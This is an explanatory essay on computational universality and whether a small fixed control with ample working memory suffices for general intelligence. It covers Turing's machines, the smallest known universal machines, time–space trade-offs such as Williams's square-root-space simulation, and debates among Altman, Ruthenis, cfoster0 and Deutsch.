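# Computational universality and the claim that a small control with enough working memory suffices for general intelligence

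## The claim and the machine it describes

A universal machine is a computing device that can imitate any other computing device once its memory holds a description of that device. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that such machines exist. The fixed part of one can be just a short table of rules, with everything else in a memory that the machine reads and writes. Some people argue that since a few rules and enough memory suffice for any computation, and thinking is a kind of computation, they should also suffice for thinking. On this view, the remaining work is to build larger memories and faster processors.

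Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a system roughly like this in 2025. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be* quotes his ideal as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", which runs very fast and has a trillion tokens of context and every tool one could imagine. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the context is the text that a language model can read at one time.) In Altman's view, it hardly matters which facts the model holds, because it can find what it lacks by searching, simulating and reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* records a conversation with founders that year in which he gave a version closer to the theory of computation. In that version, the model is never retrained, so its weights, the numbers set by training, never change. Its context holds all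 of a person's conversations, books and emails, and new ones are added throughout the person's life. Altman said that this is out of reach today and that he thinks of everything else as a compromise on this ideal.

In older terms, the unchanging model in his picture acts as a *finite control*, the fixed, finite set of rules that determines each step of a machine from its current state and what it reads. The context acts as *working memory*, the storage that the machine reads and writes while it runs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a similar idea, a "cognitive core", a small model that keeps the procedures of thought and looks facts up.

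### The Turing machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of calculation with very few parts. It has a tape, a strip of squares that never runs out, and each square is either blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. A head scans one square at a time. The control is always in one of finitely many states. At each step a table takes the current state and the scanned symbol and fixes what happens next: which symbol to write, which way to move the head, and which state to enter. As a function, the table is

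δ(q, s) = (s′, d, q′)

where q is the current state, s the scanned symbol, s′ the symbol to write, d the direction of the move and q′ the next state. With k states and m symbols (counting the blank as one) the table has at most k × m lines, and it stays the same however long the machine runs. The table is the finite control and the tape is the working memory.

Stopping such a machine and restarting it later requires recording the state of the control, the contents of the tape, and the position of the head. Together these are the machine's *configuration*. Turing called this the "complete configuration" and used "configuration" for just the state and the scanned symbol.

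One of his examples has a single state and three rules. If the scanned square is blank, write 0. If it holds 0, move two squares right and write 1. If it holds 1, move two squares right and write 0. On a blank tape the machine goes through these configurations:

| Steps taken | Tape, squares 1 to 7 | Square scanned | What the rules require next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | _ _ _ _ _ _ _ | 1 | blank: write 0 |
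| 1 | 0 _ _ _ _ _ _ | 1 | 0: two right, write 1 |
| 2 | 0 _ 1 _ _ _ _ | 3 | 1: two right, write 0 |
| 3 | 0 _ 1 _ 0 _ _ | 5 | 0: two right, write 1 |
| 4 | 0 _ 1 _ 0 _ 1 | 7 | 1: two right, write 0 |

The machine never stops, and prints 0101… on every other square. The squares between are for rough notes, which this machine does not need.

Turing also gave a four-state table for the same sequence. That machine moves one square at a time and scans only blank squares, so only its state records its place in the pattern. The one-state machine finds its place by reading the last figure on the tape. It needs fewer states partly because its table format allows several moves in one line, but also because information can be stored in the memory instead of the control.

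The exchange is not symmetric, though, as the next example in Turing's paper shows. The sequence is 001011011101111…, with runs of 1s that grow by one each time. A machine that never read its own writing could not print it. Such a machine has finitely many states, so it would eventually return to an earlier one and repeat the same output from then on, whereas this sequence never starts repeating because its runs keep growing. Turing's machine needs only five states, however long the runs become, because it uses the tape to count. It marks each 1 in the latest run with an x on the neighbouring square, then moves back and forth, writing a new 1 at the end for each x it erases, plus one more.

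### Why the control is finite

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated, and Turing derived his machine from what such a person does. He begins with paper ruled in squares like a child's arithmetic book, and puts the squares in a single line, since calculation doesn't depend on a second dimension. The number of different symbols is finite, because among infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart. There is also a limit, B, to the number of squares a person can take in at once, and seeing more requires looking again. Turing's example is two long rows of nines, one a digit longer than the other, which nobody can tell apart at a glance. What the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind". Turing takes the number of these states to be finite too, because among infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would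 confuse them.

He then breaks the work into steps too simple to divide further. Each step changes a single symbol or shifts attention to a square within a fixed distance L of one already in view, and may also change the person's state of mind. A machine with one state for each state of mind can take the same steps.

Turing adds that the limit on states of mind matters little, because a person can avoid a more complicated state by writing more symbols on the paper. The inference from universality to intelligence depends heavily on that remark. Without it, the analysis of the human calculator shows only that the control is finite, so the control could still be enormous.

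Turing offered a second version of the argument that does not assume states of mind come in separate, countable units, which someone might doubt. In this version, the person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. Before leaving, they must write a note that explains how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is a finite string of symbols. The tape and the note together then fully describe the condition of the work at any moment.

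### Universality and the Church-Turing thesis

Each machine so far does one job. Turing's universal machine can do the job of any of them when given that machine's table of rules as a string of symbols. Turing writes the i-th state as the letter D followed by i letters A, a blank as D, the figure 0 as DC and the figure 1 as DCC. The first line of the four-state machine above becomes DADDCRDAA: in state 1 (DA), on a blank (D), write 0 (DC), move right (R), enter state 2 (DAA). The whole machine takes 47 characters, including a semicolon after each line.

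The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape and writes out, in order, the configurations that the described machine would pass through. In each round it finds the state and scanned symbol in the latest configuration, then compares them letter by letter with the instructions until it reaches the one that matches. It copies the configuration to the end of the tape with the changes that instruction requires, and prints any 0 or 1 that the described machine would have printed. The universal machine's own table is the same for every task, but each new task needs a new description. Here, *program* means the description placed in memory before the start.

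A universal machine can carry out any computation that some Turing machine can, but there are well-posed questions that no Turing machine can settle. Turing proved in the same paper that no machine can determine, for every machine whose description it receives, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

The usual answer to whether Turing machines cover everything that should count as computation is the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common wording: a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. "Effective" is a technical term, which the philosopher Jack Copeland defines by four conditions in his text of the entry, reproduced with comments in Calculemus' *CT thesis*. The method consists of finitely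 many exact instructions. If carried out without error, it always gives the result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity. Because this notion is informal, the thesis is not a theorem. Turing conceded that any argument for it must ultimately appeal to intuition.

The last of Copeland's conditions matters most for claims about minds. The thesis concerns what people can do when they follow a definite method without ingenuity. It does not address whether all human thinking amounts to following some such method, perhaps one that nobody has written down. Many writers have read more into it. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presents it as a limit on human thought: if a Turing machine cannot solve a problem, people cannot solve it by thinking either. He adds that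 this is a conjecture and not part of mathematics. Pigliucci (2013) objects to defenders of the computational theory of mind who invoke the thesis as though it proved their view mathematically. Their view may still be correct, but they need a different argument for it.

### Turing's estimates and the child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a test called the imitation game, rather than using the thesis to argue that machines can think. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Universality then let him narrow the question to whether one particular digital computer, C, could play the game well given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate programme.

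Turing answered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, and so not a discrete machine, by arguing that only the conversation has to match and the inner workings may differ. If someone asked a continuous calculating device for the value of π, a digital computer could not predict its exact output. But the computer could pick 3.13, 3.14 or 3.15 with sensible probabilities, and an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two apart.

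Turing put the storage of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits and said 10⁷ was practicable with existing techniques. He cited estimates for the brain ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. He favoured the lower end and supposed that most of this capacity was used for visual impressions, so 10⁹ should be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought computers were probably already fast enough, since their counterparts to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected that in about fifty years a machine with this much storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions.

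He worried more about the programme. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. At that rate they would produce about 10⁹ digits, the same as his figure for storage, so he was in effect assuming that people would have to fill the entire memory by hand.

Turing wanted a "more expeditious method" and proposed to write a programme for a child's mind and then teach it. In his view, an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education, and other experience. He guessed that the initial state is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He thought teaching the programme might take about as much work as teaching a human child.

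Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, but hoped an intelligent experimenter would be quicker. Rewards and punishments could do only part of the teaching, because a pupil that learns in no other way receives roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets. The teacher would also need a channel for plain statements and orders. Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as general principles allow or have a complete system of logical inference built in. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success.

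Turing also addressed how a machine with fixed rules can learn. The puzzle is that learning seems to change the rules, yet they already describe how the machine will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that describe the machine completely never change, while learning alters more limited, temporary rules. In present terms, the finite control stays the same and the contents of working memory change. Altman's model with frozen weights and a growing context would have to learn in the same way.

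### The argument in steps, and three claims

With these terms in place, the inference from universality to intelligence looks like this:

1. Thinking is computation. Whatever a person does in thinking, some Turing machine can do.
2. A small finite control is universal. With the right program in its memory, it can carry out any computation.
3. So a small control with enough working memory can think.
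4. So what remains is hardware: more memory and more speed.

Premise 1 goes beyond the Church-Turing thesis because it covers all thinking, not only the parts that people do by rote. Premise 2 rests on Turing's theorem and on results about how small a universal control can be. Step 3 follows from these premises if "enough working memory" covers the memory's contents as well as its capacity, because premise 2 requires the right program and a large blank tape contains no program. Step 4 adds a claim about what people already have and what they still lack, which neither premise covers.

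People may therefore mean any of three things when they say that a small control with a large memory is enough for general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across about as wide a range as humans do.

The *existence claim* is that some small control, with the right contents in memory, behaves with general intelligence. It would be true if a suitable 10⁹-digit programme for Turing's computer C were possible, even if no one could ever write it. The minimum length of these contents is a question about Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

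The *learning claim* is that a small control which starts with nearly empty memory can become generally intelligent from experience. If it is true, the existence claim is also true, because a copy of the machine's memory after it has learned would be an example of the right contents. The existence claim does not imply the learning claim, since the right contents might exist even if a simple learner would never arrive at them, or would need far more experience than any teacher could supply. Anyone who makes the learning claim therefore also has to say something about how the machine would acquire those contents.

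The *hardware claim* is that only more memory and speed are still missing. The learning claim requires only that a suitable control exists, even if nobody has thought of it yet. The hardware claim requires a control that people already know how to build, and either a finished program for it or a working way to teach it. If the hardware claim is true, someone given a computer of unlimited size and speed tomorrow could load it with what is already known and get general intelligence. If only the learning claim is true, people would still have to find the right child machine, though a fast computer might shorten the search.

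Neither Turing nor Altman, whose descriptions come closest to the argument, has put hardware first. Turing thought that engineering would probably keep up and called the problem "mainly one of programming". When asked at the Sequoia Capital event which ingredient people underrate, Altman answered that big algorithmic breakthroughs still have the highest leverage, and that a few improvements of ten or a hundred times probably remain. At a conference in June 2025, he was asked what he would do with a thousand times more computing power. His first thought was to use it for AI research to find out how to build a better model, and then to ask that model what to do with the hardware. He also said, as Evans (2025) reports in *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that letting a model reason for longer, or try a hard problem more often, already gives much better answers.

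## How small a universal control can be, and what it leaves to the program

Turing proved that a universal control exists but did not ask how small it could be. The mathematician Claude Shannon raised that question in 1956, measuring a machine by its number of states and symbols. He showed that a designer can always trade one for the other, so a universal machine needs only two symbols if it has enough states, or only two states if it has enough symbols.

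A designer can get down to two symbols by replacing each original symbol with a block of 0s and 1s. The new machine reads a block one digit at a time, so it needs extra states to keep track of the digits it has already read. The designer can instead get down to two states by enlarging the alphabet so that the symbol in a square can also record the original machine's state. The control then has to store very little, like Turing's one-state machine for 0101…, which found its place by reading the tape. One state is too few for a universal machine, as Shannon claimed, but Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, report that his definition of universality was too strict for a general proof, which came only in 1968.

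### From Minsky's machine to 22 instructions

In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed to find the smallest universal machine, and in 1962 Minsky found one with 7 states and 4 symbols. Its rule table has 7 × 4 = 28 entries. Each entry specifies a symbol to write, one of two directions to move and a state to enter, so there are 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 possible entries. Each entry therefore takes log₂ 56 ≈ 5.81 bits (binary digits), and the whole table takes 28 × 5.81 ≈ 163 bits, or about 20 bytes, which is normally enough to store 20 letters of English text. Counting "halt" as a 57th possible entry adds less than one bit to the total. Turing thought 10⁹ binary digits would be enough for the imitation game, which is about six million times the size of Minsky's table.

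Minsky's table could be this short because his machine does not imitate other Turing machines directly. It imitates 2-tag systems, simpler devices that go back to work by the logician Emil Post in the 1920s. A 2-tag system has a string of symbols and a rule for each symbol. At each step it reads the first symbol, adds the string that this symbol's rule prescribes to the end, and deletes the first two symbols. With the three rules a → bc, b → a and c → aaa, a string of three a's develops like this:

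aaa, abc, cbc, caaa, aaaaa

Three a's have become five. Further steps give runs of eight, four, two and one, and then the system stops because it has no pair left to delete. The rules halve an even run and turn an odd run of n into one of (3n + 1)/2. Whether every run eventually shrinks to one is the Collatz problem, a famous question in number theory, so even three short rules can produce behavior that is very hard to predict.

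Minsky and John Cocke proved that 2-tag systems can imitate any Turing machine. A control that imitates a 2-tag system only has to find the rule for the first symbol, copy that rule's string to the end of the data, delete the first two symbols and repeat. The tape holds the tag system's rules, which encode whatever machine the user wants to imitate.

Yurii Rogozhin extended the method to a series of machines, including one with 4 states, 6 symbols and 22 instructions. Neary and Woods later found the smallest known standard machines with two, three, four and five symbols, which have 15, 9, 6 and 5 states respectively. There are also proofs that no machine with 2 symbols and 2 or 3 states is universal if it reserves one rule for halting. Liudmila Pavlotskaya claimed the same for 2 states and 3 symbols but did not publish a proof.

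### What the smallest machines cost in time

Imitating a machine that imitates another machine is slow. Cocke and Minsky's method wrote the imitated tape in unary, using n marks for the number n, so a tape of 30 binary digits could need about a billion marks. As a result, running time grew exponentially. For decades it seemed quite possible that very small universal machines had to be exponentially slow.

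Neary and Woods found a way for 2-tag systems to imitate Turing machines efficiently. If the imitated machine takes t steps, Minsky's and Rogozhin's machines now take at most on the order of t⁴ log² t steps, and Neary and Woods's smallest machines take t⁶. Somewhat larger machines take only t². At a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors, imitating a thousand-step computation takes a millisecond at the t² rate, a little over a day at t⁴ log² t, and about 32 years at t⁶. These are the best known methods, and nobody has proved that such a small control has to be this slow.

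The existence claim sets no time limit, so none of these figures refute it. The hardware claim is about machines that people could build, and the smallest possible control is a poor choice for those because a few more lines in the rule table can save more time than any plausible improvement in processors.

### Smaller controls on prepared tapes

Even smaller machines exist if the designer may also fill the rest of the tape, which in an ordinary universal machine starts blank outside a finite string. A *weakly universal* machine starts with fixed patterns that repeat forever on both sides of its input. An ordinary machine typically marks symbols in its program as it reads an instruction, and needs rules to restore them before it reads the next. A machine with endless copies of the program beside its input doesn't need those rules, because it can move on to a fresh copy.

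The smallest known weakly universal machines have 2 states and 4 symbols, 3 states and 3 symbols, or 6 states and 2 symbols. They simulate Rule 110, which updates every cell in a row of 0s and 1s at the same time. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. The rule takes only eight bits to specify, one for each pattern of three cells, yet it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row.

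In 1977 Hans Kleine Büning and Thomas Ottmann described a machine with 2 states and 3 symbols that never writes anything. Its tape is a two-dimensional sheet of repeating blocks, each containing the entire program. The head's position within a block records which instruction comes next, and its distances from the two edges of the sheet, counted in blocks, are the two numbers the program works with. The head's position therefore serves as working memory. This method causes a doubly exponential slowdown.

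Stephen Wolfram conjectured in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that one particular machine with 2 states and 3 symbols is universal on an ordinary one-dimensional tape. These are all of its rules:

| Scanned symbol | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 1, move right, enter B | write 2, move left, enter A |
| 1 | write 2, move left, stay in A | write 2, move right, stay in B |
| 2 | write 1, move left, stay in A | write 0, move right, enter A |

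In May 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof or disproof that the machine is universal, and in October his company announced that Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, had won. Smith first showed that the machine, which never halts, can simulate any finite number of steps of a system related to the 2-tag system. To extend this to computations of unlimited length, he needed a starting tape with an infinite, non-repeating pattern.

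The difficulty is the starting tape. If it can hold any pattern, someone could work out the answers in advance and write them on it, and a machine that only moved along the tape would seem universal. Smith therefore also had to show that the process that constructs his pattern is not itself universal. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that similar techniques would make a linear bounded automaton universal, although such a machine can use only as much tape as its input takes up and is provably not universal. Smith replied that someone would have to restart that machine by hand, whereas his construction restarts without help. Martin Davis, a member of the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had checked the proof before the announcement. Wolfram's journal *Complex Systems* published the proof in 2020. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Smith's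 result holds only if a universal machine may start from a tape like his and never halt.

The next table counts the bits of each control in the same way as for Minsky's machine.

| Machine | States × symbols | Rule table | Tape outside the input | Steps needed to imitate t steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's | 7 × 4 | 163 bits | blank | t⁴ log² t |
| Rogozhin's | 4 × 6 | 134 bits | blank | t⁴ log² t |
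| Smallest with four symbols | 6 × 4 | 134 bits | blank | t⁶ |
| Smallest weakly universal | 2 × 4 | 32 bits | repeating pattern on both sides | a fixed power of t |
| Wolfram's | 2 × 3 | 22 bits | infinite pattern that never repeats | no efficient method known |

The last two controls are so much smaller because their tapes hold more at the start. The size of a control therefore means little without a description of its starting tape.

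### What a universal machine does without a program

A universal machine with a blank tape has no program to simulate. A small control can still be very active on a blank tape. Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that prints more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ 1s and then halts, but this activity doesn't solve any problem that someone has set.

A universal machine can play chess with one program and calculate wages with another. Its control is the same in both cases, so the program explains the difference. If a third program made the machine generally intelligent, the program would explain that too. The existence claim allows for this, but the claim then depends very little on the control being small, because any universal control would do, including one whose designer gave no thought to intelligence.

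The fixed model in Altman's picture is more than a bare interpreter. Its weights already contain whatever training has put there, so part of the program is inside the control. We therefore can't infer from Minsky's 163-bit table how small that model could be.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds a similar point into a formula. He defines the intelligence density of a system S as

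I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that S can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of its full description, including program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. A universal machine with no program has a single output, so N = 1, log N = 0, and its score is zero. Choi concludes that universality is a property of the interpreter, the part that carries out instructions, and not of intelligence.

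The zero depends on what counts as input. A universal machine will produce endlessly many different outputs if someone keeps feeding it programs. If those programs counted as input, N would grow without limit while C stayed tiny, and the bare machine would get an excellent score. Choi avoids this by counting the tape's initial contents as part of the system's description. This is reasonable here, because otherwise the machine would get credit for the work of whoever wrote the programs.

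Choi does not object to a control being small. His main example is a man with a scratchpad who can only add single digits and carry. To multiply 3 by 4, the man keeps a running total and a counter, and adds 3 until the counter reads 4. For 34 × 27 he follows the same rule with more paper. The description of the man stays the same length however long the numbers get, while the number of different answers he can give grows without limit. Choi says that such a system "knows" its domain, unlike a lookup table, which stores every answer separately and whose score falls towards zero. He finds the same arrangement in language models, which apply fixed weights repeatedly to a growing context, and in people who work with pencil and paper.

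However, the man with the scratchpad knows only multiplication. In Choi's classification, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all pass the same test, so passing it does not show generality. Choi expects a system that covers many domains to have a long description. He puts a large language model at about 10¹² parameters and the brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, and attributes their low scores per bit to their breadth. But these are rough sizes of existing systems, and a much shorter description might do the same work.

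### A missing algorithm or missing content

If the program supplies the intelligence, it could still be either a compact algorithm for thinking or an enormous stock of learned material. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, debated this with a critic, username cfoster0, in the comments on his post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argues in the post that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He models this on Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough memory. He thinks people have that ability too, because they can form a mental model of any mathematical object, using pen and paper if it is too large to keep in mind.

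In reply to cfoster0, Ruthenis says a system needs both a universal way to describe new environments and a separate planning algorithm that can take any such description and work out what to do. He calls only the planning algorithm general intelligence, and treats universality as its prerequisite. A system with universality alone could model an unfamiliar situation but could not use the model to choose its actions.

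He asks the reader to imagine forgetting everything about tic-tac-toe, hearing the rules again, and having an hour to think before playing an opponent that moves at random. He expects that anyone would win comfortably. They would start by analysing the rules and see that the centre square is a good choice before playing any games in their head. He thinks animals cannot learn this way, and that they find out whether a new fruit is good by eating it.

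cfoster0 agrees that there is a threshold but thinks it is very low. Combining memory with finite control is enough to cross it, and many animals have both. Beyond it, improvement comes mostly from more memory and better algorithms, and neither has a second sharp threshold. General planning methods already exist too, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings, but cfoster0 knows of no great gains from adopting them. What sets humans apart, on this view, is accumulated content: the concepts, abstractions and rules of thumb that language and culture allow each generation to pass on. The tic-tac-toe example cannot decide the matter, because nobody can explain the rules to an animal that has no language. It would fail even if it had the same planning algorithm as a person.

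Ruthenis replies that if a simple general algorithm worked without a lot of complicated data, researchers would have found it last century, when they tried to write intelligence by hand as explicit symbols and rules. He believes the algorithm is useful only when it has a rich model of the world and many heuristics to work with. cfoster0 answers that the older research did succeed, one ability at a time, citing planning programs, proof assistants and computer algebra. Ruthenis also denies that language and culture are a rival explanation, since he thinks neither could exist without the special algorithm. cfoster0 sees no need for such an algorithm, because language could have grown out of abilities that other animals share. A further reply raises the question of why, in that case, so few species have developed anything like the culture of early humans.

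Neither offers a measurement that would settle this, and Ruthenis says that they would need mathematical frameworks and experiments to get further. The difference between humans and apes fits both theories. They agree that universality is not enough and that a capable mind needs a great deal of content. cfoster0 adds that the existence of very small universal machines does not make it easy to find programs for them that do what someone wants.

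If Ruthenis is right, extra memory and speed would be of little use to a system without the planning algorithm. On cfoster0's view, no special algorithm is missing, but somebody or something still has to accumulate the content. This is a smaller problem for the hardware claim, because a machine with enough memory might be able to absorb much of what people have already written.

### Universal explainers, and how common universality is

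The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that such minds can differ only in speed and memory. This differs from the hardware claim because it concerns minds that can already create explanations, an ability he does not think anyone knows how to program. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online post that quotes and criticises his essay "Creative Blocks", reports his conclusion that the main obstacle is philosophical. He accepts the existence claim because he thinks the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible, but he rejects the hardware claim.

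Deutsch also argues that what is missing must be fairly small. Humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information for it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. One reader of the post replies that intelligence might need four components, A, B, C and D, of which chimpanzees have the first three. The genetic difference would then show only that D is small, and D is useless without the others, so someone building a machine from nothing would need all four. The post also suggests that some of the information may come from the mother's influence on the growing foetus, and later from the surrounding culture, rather than from DNA. The four-component model seems to me the stronger reply, because it works even if all the information is genetic.

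Computational universality is too common to distinguish minds from other systems. Rule 110 is universal, at least in the weak sense, and so is Langton's ant, a rule for moving around a grid that flips each square as it leaves. Hava Siegelmann and Maurice Margenstern built a universal network from nine artificial neurons. None of these is a candidate for intelligence. Deutsch can accept this, because being able to explain anything is a stronger property than being able to compute anything. But then the results about small machines do not support his view, since no theorem like Turing's shows that a small control can be a universal explainer.

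A commenter on Ruthenis's post similarly objects that human intelligence may be Turing-complete, but that this is no argument for general intelligence. According to the commenter, the conscious part of the mind can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program, while the rest is much more powerful but less flexible. Another commenter can see a sharp line between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only by assuming the unlimited memory and speed of an ideal Turing machine. This commenter sees a wide range of ability to model the world among actual minds, which have limited resources, and attributes the range partly to differences in resources and partly to accumulated knowledge.

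## How much memory and time are sufficient

The inference from universality to thinking requires "enough" working memory. A Turing machine always has enough because its tape never runs out, but nobody can build such a tape. The AI researcher Pei Wang complains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that theoretical models often ignore this limit, or take "finite" to mean as large as the task needs. An exact answer to how much is enough has to give both a number of memory cells and a number of steps, because a machine can sometimes use fewer of one by using more of the other.

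### Counting configurations

Take a machine with q control states and a memory of s cells, each of which holds 0 or 1. There are q possible states, s possible positions for the head and 2ˢ ways to fill the cells, so the machine has at most

q × s × 2ˢ

configurations. With one state and two cells, that is 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. Suppose the machine has these two rules: on a 0, write 1 and move left; on a 1, write 0 and move right. If the head is already at the end of the memory, it stays where it is.

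| Steps taken | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After two steps both cells hold 0, as they did at the start, but the head has moved, so the configuration is new. After six steps the machine returns to the configuration it had after two. The rules always give the same next step from the same configuration, so the machine repeats these four configurations forever. It never reaches two of the eight configurations.

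A deterministic machine with bounded memory eventually enters a loop unless it halts. With q control states and s binary memory cells, it has q × s × 2ˢ possible configurations. After that many steps, it must have repeated at least one, because its starting configuration also counts. Since a deterministic machine's rules never leave a choice, it then repeats the same steps forever.

A computer with a fixed memory is therefore a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of possible states and a rule that leads from each to the next. Strictly speaking, it isn't universal, because it can't, for example, continue Turing's sequence 001011011101111… forever. If new input keeps arriving, the machine doesn't have to loop, but it still can't distinguish more input histories than it has states. A machine that learns from experience will eventually have to overwrite or compress what it has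 recorded.

Even a small machine would run out of time long before it reached this limit, though. A control with seven states and 100 one-bit cells, less than 13 bytes of memory, has up to 8.9 × 10³² configurations. At a billion steps a second, it could run for about two million times the age of the universe before it had to repeat a configuration. With the 10⁹ binary digits of memory that Turing thought enough for the imitation game, the number of configurations is about 300 million digits long.

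A designer could remove the memory altogether by giving every configuration its own control state. By the same count, the machine with seven states and 100 cells would then need 8.9 × 10³² states, and each further cell would more than double that number. With memory, the control can stay small while its task grows, because extra memory cells provide the additional configurations.

### What memory buys in place of time

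Complexity theory, the study of the time and memory that computations need, often uses *multitape* machines, which have several tapes with a head on each. TIME[t] is the class of problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE[s] is the class it can solve with about s cells. Two relations between them are easy to prove if s is at least the length of the input:

TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[t]

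SPACE[s] ⊆ TIME[2^O(s)]

The sign ⊆ means the class on the right contains every problem in the class on the left, and O(s) means at most some constant multiple of s. The first relation holds because a head reaches at most one new cell per step. The second follows from the earlier configuration count, since a machine that runs for more steps than it has configurations must repeat one and will never halt.

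A machine can reuse a memory cell but not a time step, as *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025) points out, so one would expect a computation to need fewer cells than steps. For about fifty years, researchers could prove only a small saving. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that a computation of t steps needs only about t / log t cells. Williams then proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that about √(t log t) cells are enough. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is 25 billion cells and the new one is 6.3 million.

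His proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. A head can't move far in b steps, so the outcome of a block depends only on the machine's state at the end of the previous block and on a few stretches of tape, each last changed in some earlier block. To find the outcome of the final block, the simulation computes the outcomes of those earlier blocks, which depend on still earlier ones, and so on back to the input. These dependencies form a tree with about t/b levels. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores a result of about b cells at every level, which takes about (t/b) × b = t cells and so saves no memory.

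The saving comes from a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It adds each result to whatever number some cells already hold instead of writing it into fresh cells, so all levels of the tree can share the same memory. The total falls to about b + (t/b) log b cells, and choosing b near √(t log t) makes the two parts equal. Nobody knows in advance where the heads will be in each block, so Williams's simulation tries every possible pattern of movements between blocks and rejects a pattern as soon as the calculation contradicts it.

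This recalculation is extremely slow. For each block, the Cook-Mertz method must evaluate an algebraic version of what the machine does there, which takes about 2ᵇ steps. In *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026) give the running time of the whole simulation as 2^O(√(t log t)). If the hidden constants are 1, simulating a computation of 1,000 steps would need only about 100 cells but about 10³⁰ steps, or more than 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time to 2^O(√t) by letting the machine borrow a much larger memory full of other data, provided it restores the data at the end.

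So the theorem gives no practical way to build a thinking machine with less memory. It does prove that replacing memory with time sometimes takes many more steps. Williams shows that some problems that need only about n cells, where n is the length of the input, take nearly n² steps. One is deciding whether a given machine halts on a given input using at most k cells. This can be done in exponential time by running the machine until it halts, uses more than k cells, or has taken more steps than there are configurations that fit in k cells, which means it is repeating itself. No one knows where the required time lies between n² and exponential. Most researchers believe that some problems of this kind need more steps than any fixed power of n, but no one has proved it.

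Williams's theorem also depends on tapes, where a head can only move to a neighbouring cell. Ordinary computers can jump to any address, which is called random access, and he could extend the result only to those whose sequence of addresses is easy to calculate in advance. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan cite a manuscript from OpenAI that reports a simulation of t random-access steps in about t^(4/5) cells. Nye (2025), in *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression*, claims to have removed the logarithm from Williams's bound for tapes, but Henzinger and colleagues still gave the bound with the logarithm more than a year later.

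In practice, memory and time are hard to separate. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) surveys 118 important problems and more than 800 algorithms for them, and notes that for many problems, reading and writing memory takes up most of the running time and energy. A large working memory is therefore useful only if the machine can get at the right part of it quickly.

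### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine at the opposite extreme from Williams's simulation, one that stores everything and calculates almost nothing. It is a lookup table with a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Its control only has to find the entry that matches the conversation so far and copy out the reply. An interrogator who saw only the replies could not tell it from a person.

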